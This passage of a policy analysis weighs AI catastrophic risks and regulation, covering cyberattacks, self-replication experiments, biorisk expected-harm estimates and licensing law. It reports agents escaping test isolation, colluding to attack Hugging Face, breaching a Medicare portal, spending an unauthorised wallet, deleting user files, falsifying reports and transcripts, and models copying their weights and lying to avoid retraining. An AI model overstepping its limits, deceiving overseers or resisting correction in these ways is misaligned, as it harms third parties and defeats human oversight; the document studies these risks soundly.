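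There isn't yet good evidence on how many attacks early access prevents. The rise in reported flaws shows that participants were searching harder. A fair test would compare break-ins at similar organisations with and without access, but nobody has published such a comparison.

### How much harm a cyberattack can do

Cyberattacks happen constantly, but very few come close to causing a catastrophe, and none on record has directly killed more than 50 people. Most attackers want money or secrets, and they can't collect a ransom from a victim who is dead or bankrupt. Victims can often restore their systems from backups. When hackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers switched to manual control and restored power within hours.

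The White House put the financial damage from NotPetya, a destructive program that Russian military hackers released in 2017, at about $10 billion, ten times the American threshold for catastrophic risk. The hackers did not need AI. The Binance theft was also well above $1 billion, though lawyers could argue about whether stolen cryptocurrency counts as damaged property. These cases show that skilled people can cause damage above the threshold, but they don't show how much a model would add.

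Those who worry about critical infrastructure reply that the record depends on who has been able to attack it. Disrupting a power grid or water supply has taken rare skills, mostly found in government units whose superiors fear retaliation. A model that supplied those skills could let people with less to lose carry out such attacks. Attackers could also run many copies of it at once, so engineers might have to deal with failures at fifty sites instead of one, and a power cut could last weeks instead of hours, which would kill people in winter or in hospitals.

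Mythos Preview's three successes against the simulated industrial system are some evidence for this argument. In April the model failed while it was still working through the system's ordinary office computers, so that failure was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. By May the newer version could complete the whole attack. But the simulation had no defenders, and no public test includes the mechanical safety devices that real plants have or the operators who can intervene by hand.

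Some defences against cyberattacks don't depend on regulating models. A regulator can require a water company to install security updates quickly, keep its pumps off the internet and practise running them by hand. These measures work against any attacker, including one with an open-weight model or no AI, but they take years to put in place, while models have been improving in months. That difference in speed is the stronger argument for controlling access to a model.

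## Testing the case from self-replication and loss of control

Unlike the attacks described so far, loss of control involves a model attacking a target that no person chose. Self-replication would make such a model harder to stop, because its copies would keep running after somebody switched off the original.

A language model has no built-in way to copy itself. It is a large file of numbers, called weights, that other software runs, and *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains that the model normally can't read this file. This changes when somebody turns the model into an agent by connecting it to tools that carry out its commands. An agent that can reach its own weights can copy them as easily as a person copies a folder.

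### The parts of self-replication

Copying the file is only the start. To survive without its developer, a model would have to do five things.

| Part | What the model must do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the weights | Reach the file, which for a closed model sits on its developer's guarded servers | Mostly files that the testers left within reach |
| Obtain computing power | Rent a machine with suitable chips, or break into one | Simplified purchases, and break-ins to deliberately weak servers |
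| Install and run a copy | Move the file, set up the software and get the copy working | The whole process, on machines able to run the model |
| Persist | Keep the copy running when somebody tries to remove it | Separate, simplified tasks |
| Pay for it | Earn or steal money, or run on somebody else's machine | Separate, simplified tasks |

Success at one part is weak evidence that a model can complete the whole. If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at each of the five parts, and those chances are independent, it will complete all five about 8% of the time. Real chances aren't independent, because a model that is good at one computing task is usually good at others. An agent can also often retry after a failure. But a model that can't access its weights can't copy itself, however good it is at renting computers.

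RepliBench, a test from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures these parts separately. Its 20 groups of tasks include buying computing power from a cloud company and passing banks' identity checks. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the groups. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies on new machines and keep access to them. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence, undetected.

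### Tests of the whole process

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI abilities, tested several parts of self-replication together. Each agent received one written instruction to break into a named server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets it act. A run counted as a success if the copy answered questions.

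| Model | Took full control of the server | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy | The same, counting refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 64% | 19% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 58% | 56% | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 86% | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 97% | 81% | 72% |

The first three columns of percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Opus 4.5 took over the server in all 37 runs it did not refuse but produced a working copy in only six, so success at a single step can be a misleading measure of a model's ability to replicate itself.

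Success rates rose quickly from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% nine months later. OpenAI's models went from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time. Much stronger models have been released since, so these rates probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do.

The 81% refers to Opus 4.6 installing the weights of a Qwen model, which the testers gave it because its own weights were out of reach on Anthropic's servers. The Qwen models did copy themselves, but their files were on the machine where they started. An earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues was easier still, because the model also had access to the destination. Air and colleagues report that an older Qwen model succeeded in 70% of those attempts. None of these experiments required a model to take guarded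 weights, as a closed model would have to do to copy itself.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This was a single successful chain, so it doesn't give a success rate. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first jump to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. If those rates are independent, about one attempt in a thousand would get through all three.

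Copies can try again after failing, so they could spread even with a low success rate. Whether they do depends on how many new copies each one makes before somebody shuts it down, much as an epidemic depends on how many people each patient infects. At a 6% success rate, a copy needs about 17 attempts on average to replace itself. Air and colleagues found that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so with plenty of easy targets a copy could manage this within a day.

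The test servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, and stored login details where a successful intruder would find them. The agent's instructions also specified which server to attack. In the real world, an agent would have to find its own targets, and these would need expensive graphics chips, which few servers open to the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such machines is probably the main obstacle.

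The companies have meanwhile dropped self-replication from their release rules. In 2023 Altman cited it to the Senate as an example of what a licensing test should check. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic has since removed it from the abilities that trigger its stronger protections, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that doesn't hold up a release. There is a case for this, since copying does no harm in itself and the cyber skills it requires are tested separately. But the companies made the change while models' measured ability to self-replicate was rising.

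### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues told the models to replicate, so they measured whether the models could do it. Being able to replicate doesn't mean a model is likely to try without being told, and the evidence on whether it would comes from different experiments.

Some models have tried to copy themselves in staged situations. Fortune (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research in which Claude 3 Opus, under strong instructions to pursue a goal, copied what looked like its own weights to another server and then lied about it. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and others, researchers trained the same model on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to Air and colleagues, it then copied its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The gap suggests that the rate depends heavily on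 the situation, so a tester can produce high or low figures by choosing the situation.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), part of a Shanghai-led series of risk reports, uses a more everyday setting. It tests whether an agent will copy itself to other machines when it has to keep an online service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of the service down to save resources. According to Air and colleagues, a 2025 study by B. Zhang, Y. Yu and others found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under operational pressure. These results are hard to interpret because starting extra copies is a normal way to keep a busy service running. The copying would be worrying if somebody had told the agent not to do it.

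AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests by the end of 2025, as Air and colleagues also report. That is decent evidence about the models of the time, but it would be weaker evidence about models that can tell when they are being tested. AISI has confirmed that models can deliberately do badly on a test when told to, though it had not caught one doing so unprompted.

A person can also instruct a model to replicate, even if it wouldn't do so unprompted. A criminal who wanted a self-spreading program could rent a machine that runs one of the smaller Qwen models for $1 to $2 an hour and tell the model to spread. Tests of what a model does when left alone don't measure that danger. Protections around closed models don't prevent it either, because anyone can download Qwen.

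### What agents did in 2026

The incidents of 2026 arose from the agents trying to finish their assigned work rather than from a wish to survive.

The most serious incident began during a safety test in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring several models' hacking skills on 898 problems, without the safeguards that its customers' models have. Some of the problems were probably impossible, and 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had yet solved. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI's offices.

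The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated marker worked, because they assumed it would check how they had got their results. OpenAI's marker made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. Early reports said that the agents were trying to steal the answers, but METR found that they had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating.

The damage was real but limited. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and published part of it. They also gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company says its customers' data was unaffected.

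No published account of the incident describes an agent copying its own weights. The group did not need self-replication to reach 1,200 members, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents itself. A developer that runs a model at this scale already supplies the copies and pays for the computing power.

Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by mid-October. Most happened in May or June, and the company often learned of them months later. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it. In October, a model that OpenAI used to grade other models' work tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

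The Australian government learned of a similar case from OpenAI in September. On 19 June, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not email the responsible agency until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records or kept its access. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes the prime minister as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

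Another group of agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The harm was little more than vandalism. But Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet about the incident for weeks before outside researchers revealed it.

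Customers have suffered losses too. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident database entry, records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted people's files and whole business databases without their consent. An AI system wrote the entry from a news article, so it is weak evidence on the details. If the entry is right, these customers lost more than anyone is known to have lost in the Medicare breach, though the failure was much less dramatic.

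OpenAI appears in most of these cases, partly because it looked for them and published its findings. It discovered the Medicare breach during a review of "billions" of runs. Nineteen cases would be a tiny share of those runs, but the review could count only the misbehaviour it detected. Other companies' models have done similar things. By May 2026, METR had listed 44 incidents in which agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, notes that in one of them an Anthropic model broke out of a restricted environment onto the internet.

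None of these accounts describes a model that copied itself to a machine outside its developer's control and kept running there. They also describe no deaths, and no damage anywhere near the $1 billion threshold in the American definitions of catastrophic risk.

### Loss of control or poor security

Sceptics can explain the Hugging Face incident as ordinary corporate carelessness rather than an escape. OpenAI had connected its supposedly isolated test machines to a service that could reach the internet. It had switched off the usual safeguards and was not running its monitoring system on these tests. One of its teams noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the warning did not reach the people who later handled the problem.

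OpenAI's follow-up supports part of this view. It repeated the tests with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, and found that these could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also found that its existing monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI has an interest in showing that the problem is fixable, but both findings concern ordinary precautions that anyone could require.

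Poor security doesn't explain why the agents used the gap, though. A leaky test environment is harmless if the program inside never looks for a way out. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Scientific American that breaking into another firm's systems was clearly not an acceptable way to do the job. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the attack a textbook case of loss of control. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Fortune that there was no sign of a model pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* answers this sort of reassurance by arguing that misaligned AI was always expected to fail by doing what it was told in ways nobody wanted.

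Whether this was a loss of control also depends on how easily OpenAI could have stopped it. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service they were misusing, OpenAI's security team blocked one of their routes and began rebuilding the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again. An alert on 19 July led the company to discover what was happening, and it began shutting down the tests. Its engineers could have stopped the agents at any point, but for more than a week they didn't know they needed to. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its own models were responsible.

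People could probably also find and shut down escaped copies, at least at first. Copying a large model means moving a file of perhaps a hundred gigabytes or more, and running the copy keeps expensive chips busy, which the machine's owner may notice from the electricity bill. The most capable models need still more hardware, which few places have. Air and colleagues accept that defenders can detect such copying in principle, but point out that it would not stand out at AI companies, which move huge files and run busy chips all day. They also cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intruder, which leaves time for many replications of an hour each.

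The objection weakens further over time, because small models keep getting better and need less equipment. An escaped copy of a 2026 frontier model would be conspicuous, but an equally capable model that could run on a gaming computer would be much harder to spot, and there would be millions of machines to search.

### Overseeing models inside the company

A model that could help people make biological weapons endangers the public mainly once people can use it, but loss of control can begin before then. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was a research model it never intended to release. A licence required only for release would not have covered that model, and 80,000 Hours stresses that neither the public nor the government could see it.

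Internal use also makes this danger worse because the weights are easiest to reach, developers remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and they may run thousands of copies at once. The people exposed, such as Hugging Face's users or Australian patients, have no contract with the developer and no way of knowing that a test is under way. This is the strongest argument for extending oversight to internal use, and it doesn't depend on self-replication.

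The laws discussed earlier differ in how far they cover internal use. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as a critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act, but not under the matching clauses of the California and New York laws, because it injured nobody.

Requiring permission before testing is awkward, because a developer can't show that a model is safe to test without testing it. OpenAI was running its cyber tests to decide what safeguards the models needed. An agency that demanded the results first would have blocked the tests. It could instead set conditions for testing, like the containment rules for biological laboratories. OpenAI has since adopted some conditions that an inspector could check. It now requires monitoring whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless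 they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Better containment may not be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers expect similar incidents even with stronger security. OpenAI has disclosed further cases in which its models went beyond their intended boundaries during outside evaluations, including tests at AISI. Requiring independent tests would therefore also increase the number of sites that need secure test environments.

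Outsiders currently depend on the developer to learn what happened. OpenAI invited three investigators from METR and Redwood, who spent six days at the company. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public, though METR says no undisclosed redaction affected its conclusions. There was far too much material to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. METR took no payment for the work and praised OpenAI's openness. It also acknowledged that it made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

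## Estimating the expected harm when the evidence is incomplete

When officials set safety rules for cars, they can count past victims. They can't do that for AI-assisted epidemics, but they still have to decide how much a reduction in the danger is worth. The usual method is to calculate an expected value, in which a one-in-a-hundred chance of 100,000 deaths counts the same as 1,000 certain deaths. For one year of a rule about AI models, the calculation is:

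net benefit = (added probability × harm × share prevented) − (cost of the rule + lost benefits)

The added probability is how much AI models raise the chance of the event that year. The share prevented is the fraction of the extra harm that the rule stops. Lost benefits are what people would have gained from a model that the rule delays or blocks. Researchers have done the most to estimate these numbers for biological weapons.

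### What the experts' forecasts imply

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

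The difference is 1.2 percentage points, and 1.2% of 100,000 is 1,200 expected deaths a year. To compare deaths with costs, American agencies use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure, which the department adjusts for prices and incomes. At that value, 1,200 deaths come to about $17 billion a year.

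A licensing rule that prevented half of this harm would be worth about $8.5 billion a year. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every year and the rule delays each one by three months. Users then lose a quarter of the extra value each generation would bring in a year. Even if the agency cost nothing to run, the rule would pay for itself only if that extra value were below $34 billion. Nobody has a good estimate of this value. The delay might also lead to deaths if the models would have sped up medical research.

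The $17 billion estimate also depends on whose deaths are counted. It applies an American value of a statistical life to epidemic deaths worldwide. If officials counted only American deaths, and Americans died in proportion to their share of the world's population (about 4%), the total would fall to roughly $700 million.

The estimate of 1,200 may be too low for two reasons. The survey's 100,000 deaths are a minimum, so the average epidemic that qualifies would kill more. The probabilities are also medians of the experts' answers, but an expected value that weights every expert equally requires the average. If three experts answer 0.01%, 0.3% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is almost 1.8%.

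Other problems could make the estimate too high. An expert who imagines AI beating virologists probably imagines other changes too, so the test result alone may not cause the whole increase. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists on the test by April 2025, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply an annual risk of 1.5% after that result. But when Parry and colleagues later asked 77 other forecasters and experts a similar question about 2028, the median was 0.3% again. The two panels differed, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that people don't always raise their forecasts by as much as they said they would.

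### Why success at a task is not the chance of an attack

Another way to estimate the added risk is to use the laboratory trial. Suppose AI models raise the risk of an epidemic from a baseline of 0.3% by the same factor that Hong and colleagues estimated for a novice's success at a typical task.

| Effect on risk | Annual risk | Extra deaths a year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (bottom of the trial's range) | 0.22% | −78 | −$1.1 billion |
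| 1.42 times (trial's estimate) | 0.43% | 126 | $1.8 billion |
| 2.62 times (top of the trial's range) | 0.79% | 486 | $6.9 billion |
| 5 times (expert survey) | 1.5% | 1,200 | $17 billion |

The negative figure would mean that bad advice from models made would-be attackers fail more often. Even the top of the trial's range gives less than half the survey's figure.

But the proportional rule is almost certainly wrong, because laboratory skill affects only part of what an attack requires. An attacker has to want an epidemic, avoid the police, choose a pathogen that spreads between people and release it. Some of the 0.3% risk may also come from accidents rather than attacks, because Parry and colleagues count accidental leaks as human-caused outbreaks. If accidents made up half the risk and novices' skills had no effect on them, the 126 extra deaths would fall to 63.

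Parry and colleagues' forecasters also expected the risk to rise proportionally less than laboratory success. They considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the people with models succeeded, against 5% of those without. Laboratory success rises by 400% in that scenario, but their median forecast of the risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 133%, or about a third as much. Applying the same ratio to the trial's estimate gives about 42 extra deaths a year.

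The proportional rule could also underestimate the danger, because more people may try if the work is easier. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, includes this effect in a model of attacks by individuals or very small groups. The model multiplies six quantities: the number of people of a given type, the share who could make a virus, the share of those who could carry out the rest of the plan without being stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic, and the number of people the epidemic would kill.

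Righetti then supposes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus and helps them plan an attack. The number of people able to carry out an attack rises about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%, partly because Righetti assumes that graduates are less likely to try than specialists with doctorates. Expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000, and the 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000.

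The 12,000 extra deaths are ten times the number from the survey, though the increases in probability are close (0.9 and 1.2 percentage points). The death estimates differ because of the size of the epidemic, which Righetti puts at 2.5 million deaths on average.

This is an estimate for a hypothetical future. The 2025 trial found no such gain, even with an easier virus than influenza. The sources also aren't fully independent. Righetti is also an author of both the expert survey and the laboratory trial. Eleven reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates of deaths in the AI scenario, which had a median of 8,000 a year.

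### Which assumption matters most

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the uncertainty comes from. The baseline is the survey's 1,200 deaths a year and a rule that prevents half of them, or 600 a year.

| Assumption | Range | Deaths prevented a year | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting risk | 0.005% to 1% (middle half of Parry and colleagues' forecasters) | 10 to 2,000 | 200 |
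| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million (Righetti's 90% range) | 600 to 60,000 | 100 |
| AI's effect on the risk | 1.42 to 5 times (trial and survey) | 63 to 600 | 10 |
| Share the rule prevents | 10% to 90% (chosen for illustration) | 120 to 1,080 | 9 |

The estimate of expected harm depends most on the starting risk, even though the range used for that risk leaves out the most extreme half of the forecasters. It depends far less on AI's effect, which companies and researchers spend millions of dollars measuring. In Righetti's model, much of the uncertainty comes from how many people would try to cause an epidemic, which no test of an AI model can measure.

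The assumptions also reinforce one another. Righetti finds that if 10% of graduates could make a virus, up from 1%, expected deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If one graduate in a million tried each year, but the share able to make a virus stayed at 1%, the figure would stay below 33,000. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000. Changing the assumptions separately, as in the table, can therefore understate the harm in the worst cases.

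Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that probabilities for the risk from artificial general intelligence are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. Forecasts of deliberate epidemics have much the same problem. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the gains from faster research against the danger of biological catastrophe, relies on a forecasting tournament with 170 participants. It calls these forecasts probably the best available, but acknowledges that experts and skilled generalists disagreed substantially.

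The disagreement can shrink. After Parry and colleagues' forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, the range of their forecasts narrowed notably, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This convergence means that people with very different starting views responded to the same evidence, though their forecasts could still be wrong.

### Rules for models or checks on DNA orders

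In the survey by Williams and colleagues, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. That estimate fell to 0.4% if companies also adopted measures against jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, this reduction would mean 850 fewer expected deaths a year.

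A supporter of licensing can't credit it with all 850, because screening DNA orders is not a rule about AI models and can stop an attacker who never used one. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* explains that this screening was largely voluntary in the United States for decades, and that in 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate vetting.

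The 0.4% is for both measures together, so it doesn't show how much each contributes, which also depends on which is adopted first. In this scenario, AI adds 950 expected deaths a year, and the two measures reduce that to 100. If they are equally effective and work independently, either one alone would prevent about 640 deaths. Adding the other would prevent only about 210 more, because the first would already have stopped many of the same attacks. A model rule could therefore prevent about three times as many deaths in a country without DNA screening as in one that already has it.

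### The FRONTIER Act's test

The FRONTIER Act would write a version of the expected-harm calculation into law. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill, private bodies called independent verification organisations would need a government licence to assess the largest AI developers. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure" that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. They would have to consider the probability and size of both the benefits and the risk.

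The bill doesn't specify how to measure harms or benefits. One verifier might use the lower end of the forecasters' starting risk and estimate the expected harm at about $280 million a year. Another might use the upper end and get $57 billion. A model with benefits of $30 billion would pass with the first verifier and fail with the second, even if both agreed on the laboratory results. The official who licenses the verifiers would have to approve their methods, and could reduce this problem by requiring common assumptions.

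Another difficulty is that the bill's balancing test compares total benefits with total risk, whereas ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also weigh each safeguard's benefit against its cost. Suppose that a model brings its users benefits of $100 billion a year and carries a catastrophic risk valued at $17 billion. Its benefits outweigh its risk even with no safeguards, although spending $1 billion on safeguards might remove most of the danger. Officials could still demand particular safeguards through the separate minimum requirements for companies' safety plans.

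A single total also doesn't show who benefits and who is in danger. Customers and shareholders receive most of a model's benefits, while an epidemic caused with the model's help could kill people who had never used it. The developer knows most about the likely benefits but has a reason to exaggerate them.

Supporters see the bill's flexibility as an advantage. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It prefers one public standard and competing verifiers who can improve their methods. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. A broad standard stays useful longer than a list of tests, but companies won't know what they have to show until officials or courts interpret it.

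Under the bill, uncertainty counts against the developer in a verifier's assessment, which requires precautions "adequate to ensure" a result, but against the government in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, at first for 45 days on a preliminary finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary has to justify the order, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

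### Who has to prove what

The wider dispute is over what governments should do while the evidence is incomplete. In April 2024, *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, warned against acting too early. It pointed out that in 2023 experts had predicted AI would make bioterrorism easy, and some had wanted to ban open-source language models. Early in 2024, studies by RAND and OpenAI found little or no added danger. ITIF argued that a ban would have stifled innovation without addressing the main biosecurity problems. It preferred to strengthen biosecurity rules that apply whatever technology an attacker uses, a category that includes DNA screening.

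The laboratory trial supports ITIF's caution, since even the stronger models of 2025 made no clear difference to novices. But ITIF treated findings about early 2024 models as if they had largely settled the question, although RAND had limited its conclusion to that generation.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue the opposite in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They say that companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish, so a government that waits for proof before requiring disclosure may never get it. Microsoft, for example, never published a full report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. A clean record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues compare today's calls for more evidence with the delaying tactics of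 tobacco companies. The comparison has limits, because some AI companies were among the first to warn about biological weapons risks from AI.

The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between rules that limit what a company may do and rules that only make it provide information. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind, and a nutrition label requirement is the second. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone limits on AI developers, but argue that it is a reason to adopt documentation and disclosure rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such rules, including registration, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of them as of February 2025, and the United States had adopted one.

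Incomplete evidence supports monitoring more strongly than licensing. As Casper and colleagues say, a duty to register places little burden on developers. A licence requirement limits what developers may do, so by their reasoning, limited evidence can justify postponing it.

Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and others for saying that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to strong policies. They also objected that five of its 17 authors had not disclosed ties to industry. The two sides have since moved closer. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy must help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to speed up research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that evidence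 can come from simulations, theory and the history of other industries, as well as from harm that has already happened.

An agency can use the expected-harm calculation to estimate the value of better evidence. Suppose that a licence requirement costs $4 billion a year and prevents half the added deaths. Its benefit is $8.5 billion a year if the survey is right and $0.9 billion if the trial is right. If the two are equally likely, the average benefit is $4.7 billion, so requiring licences without further evidence yields an expected net gain of $0.7 billion a year. An agency that could find out which estimate was right would require licences only if it was the survey's, for an expected net gain of about $2.3 billion a year. The information is therefore worth roughly $1.6 billion a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million.

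On these invented costs, waiting a year for a decisive answer would be sensible, which supports people who want proof first. But the models tested in a year-long trial are out of date by the time it ends, so the answer may never be decisive. An epidemic during that year would also be irreversible. Both problems are reasons to collect evidence continuously, under rules already in force, rather than start a study each time somebody proposes a licence.

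### Acting on a danger that tests can't rule out

Anthropic faced the same problem in May 2025, when it was about to release Claude Opus 4. Its policy required stronger protections for any model that reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons, or that the company could not show was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to be far enough below. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic applied the stronger protections to Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them.

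Anthropic added filters that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about weapons. The filters were meant to stop extended help with a weapon, so they may let through single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. One limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them, and staff would have more chance to notice.

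Anthropic acknowledged that the filters used extra computing power, which it called moderate, and would sometimes block legitimate questions. It could remove the protections if later tests showed that the model did not need them.

Cheap measures need much less evidence to justify them than expensive ones. If an epidemic would kill 100,000 people and a measure would halve the risk added by AI, the measure would be worth $7.1 billion a year for each percentage point of annual risk that AI adds. A filter that cost $100 million a year would pay for itself if AI added more than about one chance in 7,000 of an epidemic each year, which few experts could confidently rule out. A licensing system that cost $10 billion a year, including lost benefits, would need an added risk of 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than the expert survey implies. If the average epidemic killed 2.5 million people, the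 system's benefits would easily exceed its cost at the survey's level of risk. Righetti, who uses that larger death toll, still favours targeted safeguards and compares them to requiring seat belts without banning cars.

Anthropic made this choice under its own policy. It paid for the filters, but most of the benefit went to people who weren't its customers, so a competitor under more financial pressure could reasonably expect to save money by leaving the filters out.

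## Choosing between liability, disclosure, monitoring and licensing

The law can push a developer to pay for safeguards, such as biology filters, that mostly protect other people. It can do this by letting victims sue, making the developer publish what it does about the danger, sending in inspectors, or keeping the model off the market until the filters are in place.

### When permission should come before release

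Liability works well when the threat of a lawsuit makes a company as careful as it would be if it bore all the harm itself. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, and its developer is worth $10 billion. The expected harm is $500 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the danger would be worth up to that much. But the developer can't lose more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, or $5 million if victims could prove the cause of only half of such disasters. A developer that considered only its own losses would turn down a safeguard costing $50 million a year.

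In a 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation, the economist Steven Shavell argued that regulation has the advantage when the harm exceeds what the responsible party can pay, or when that party is likely to escape a lawsuit. He argued that liability has the advantage when companies understand the danger much better than officials do. AI fits both descriptions, because a developer could never pay for the damage from an epidemic but knows far more about its own model than any agency does.

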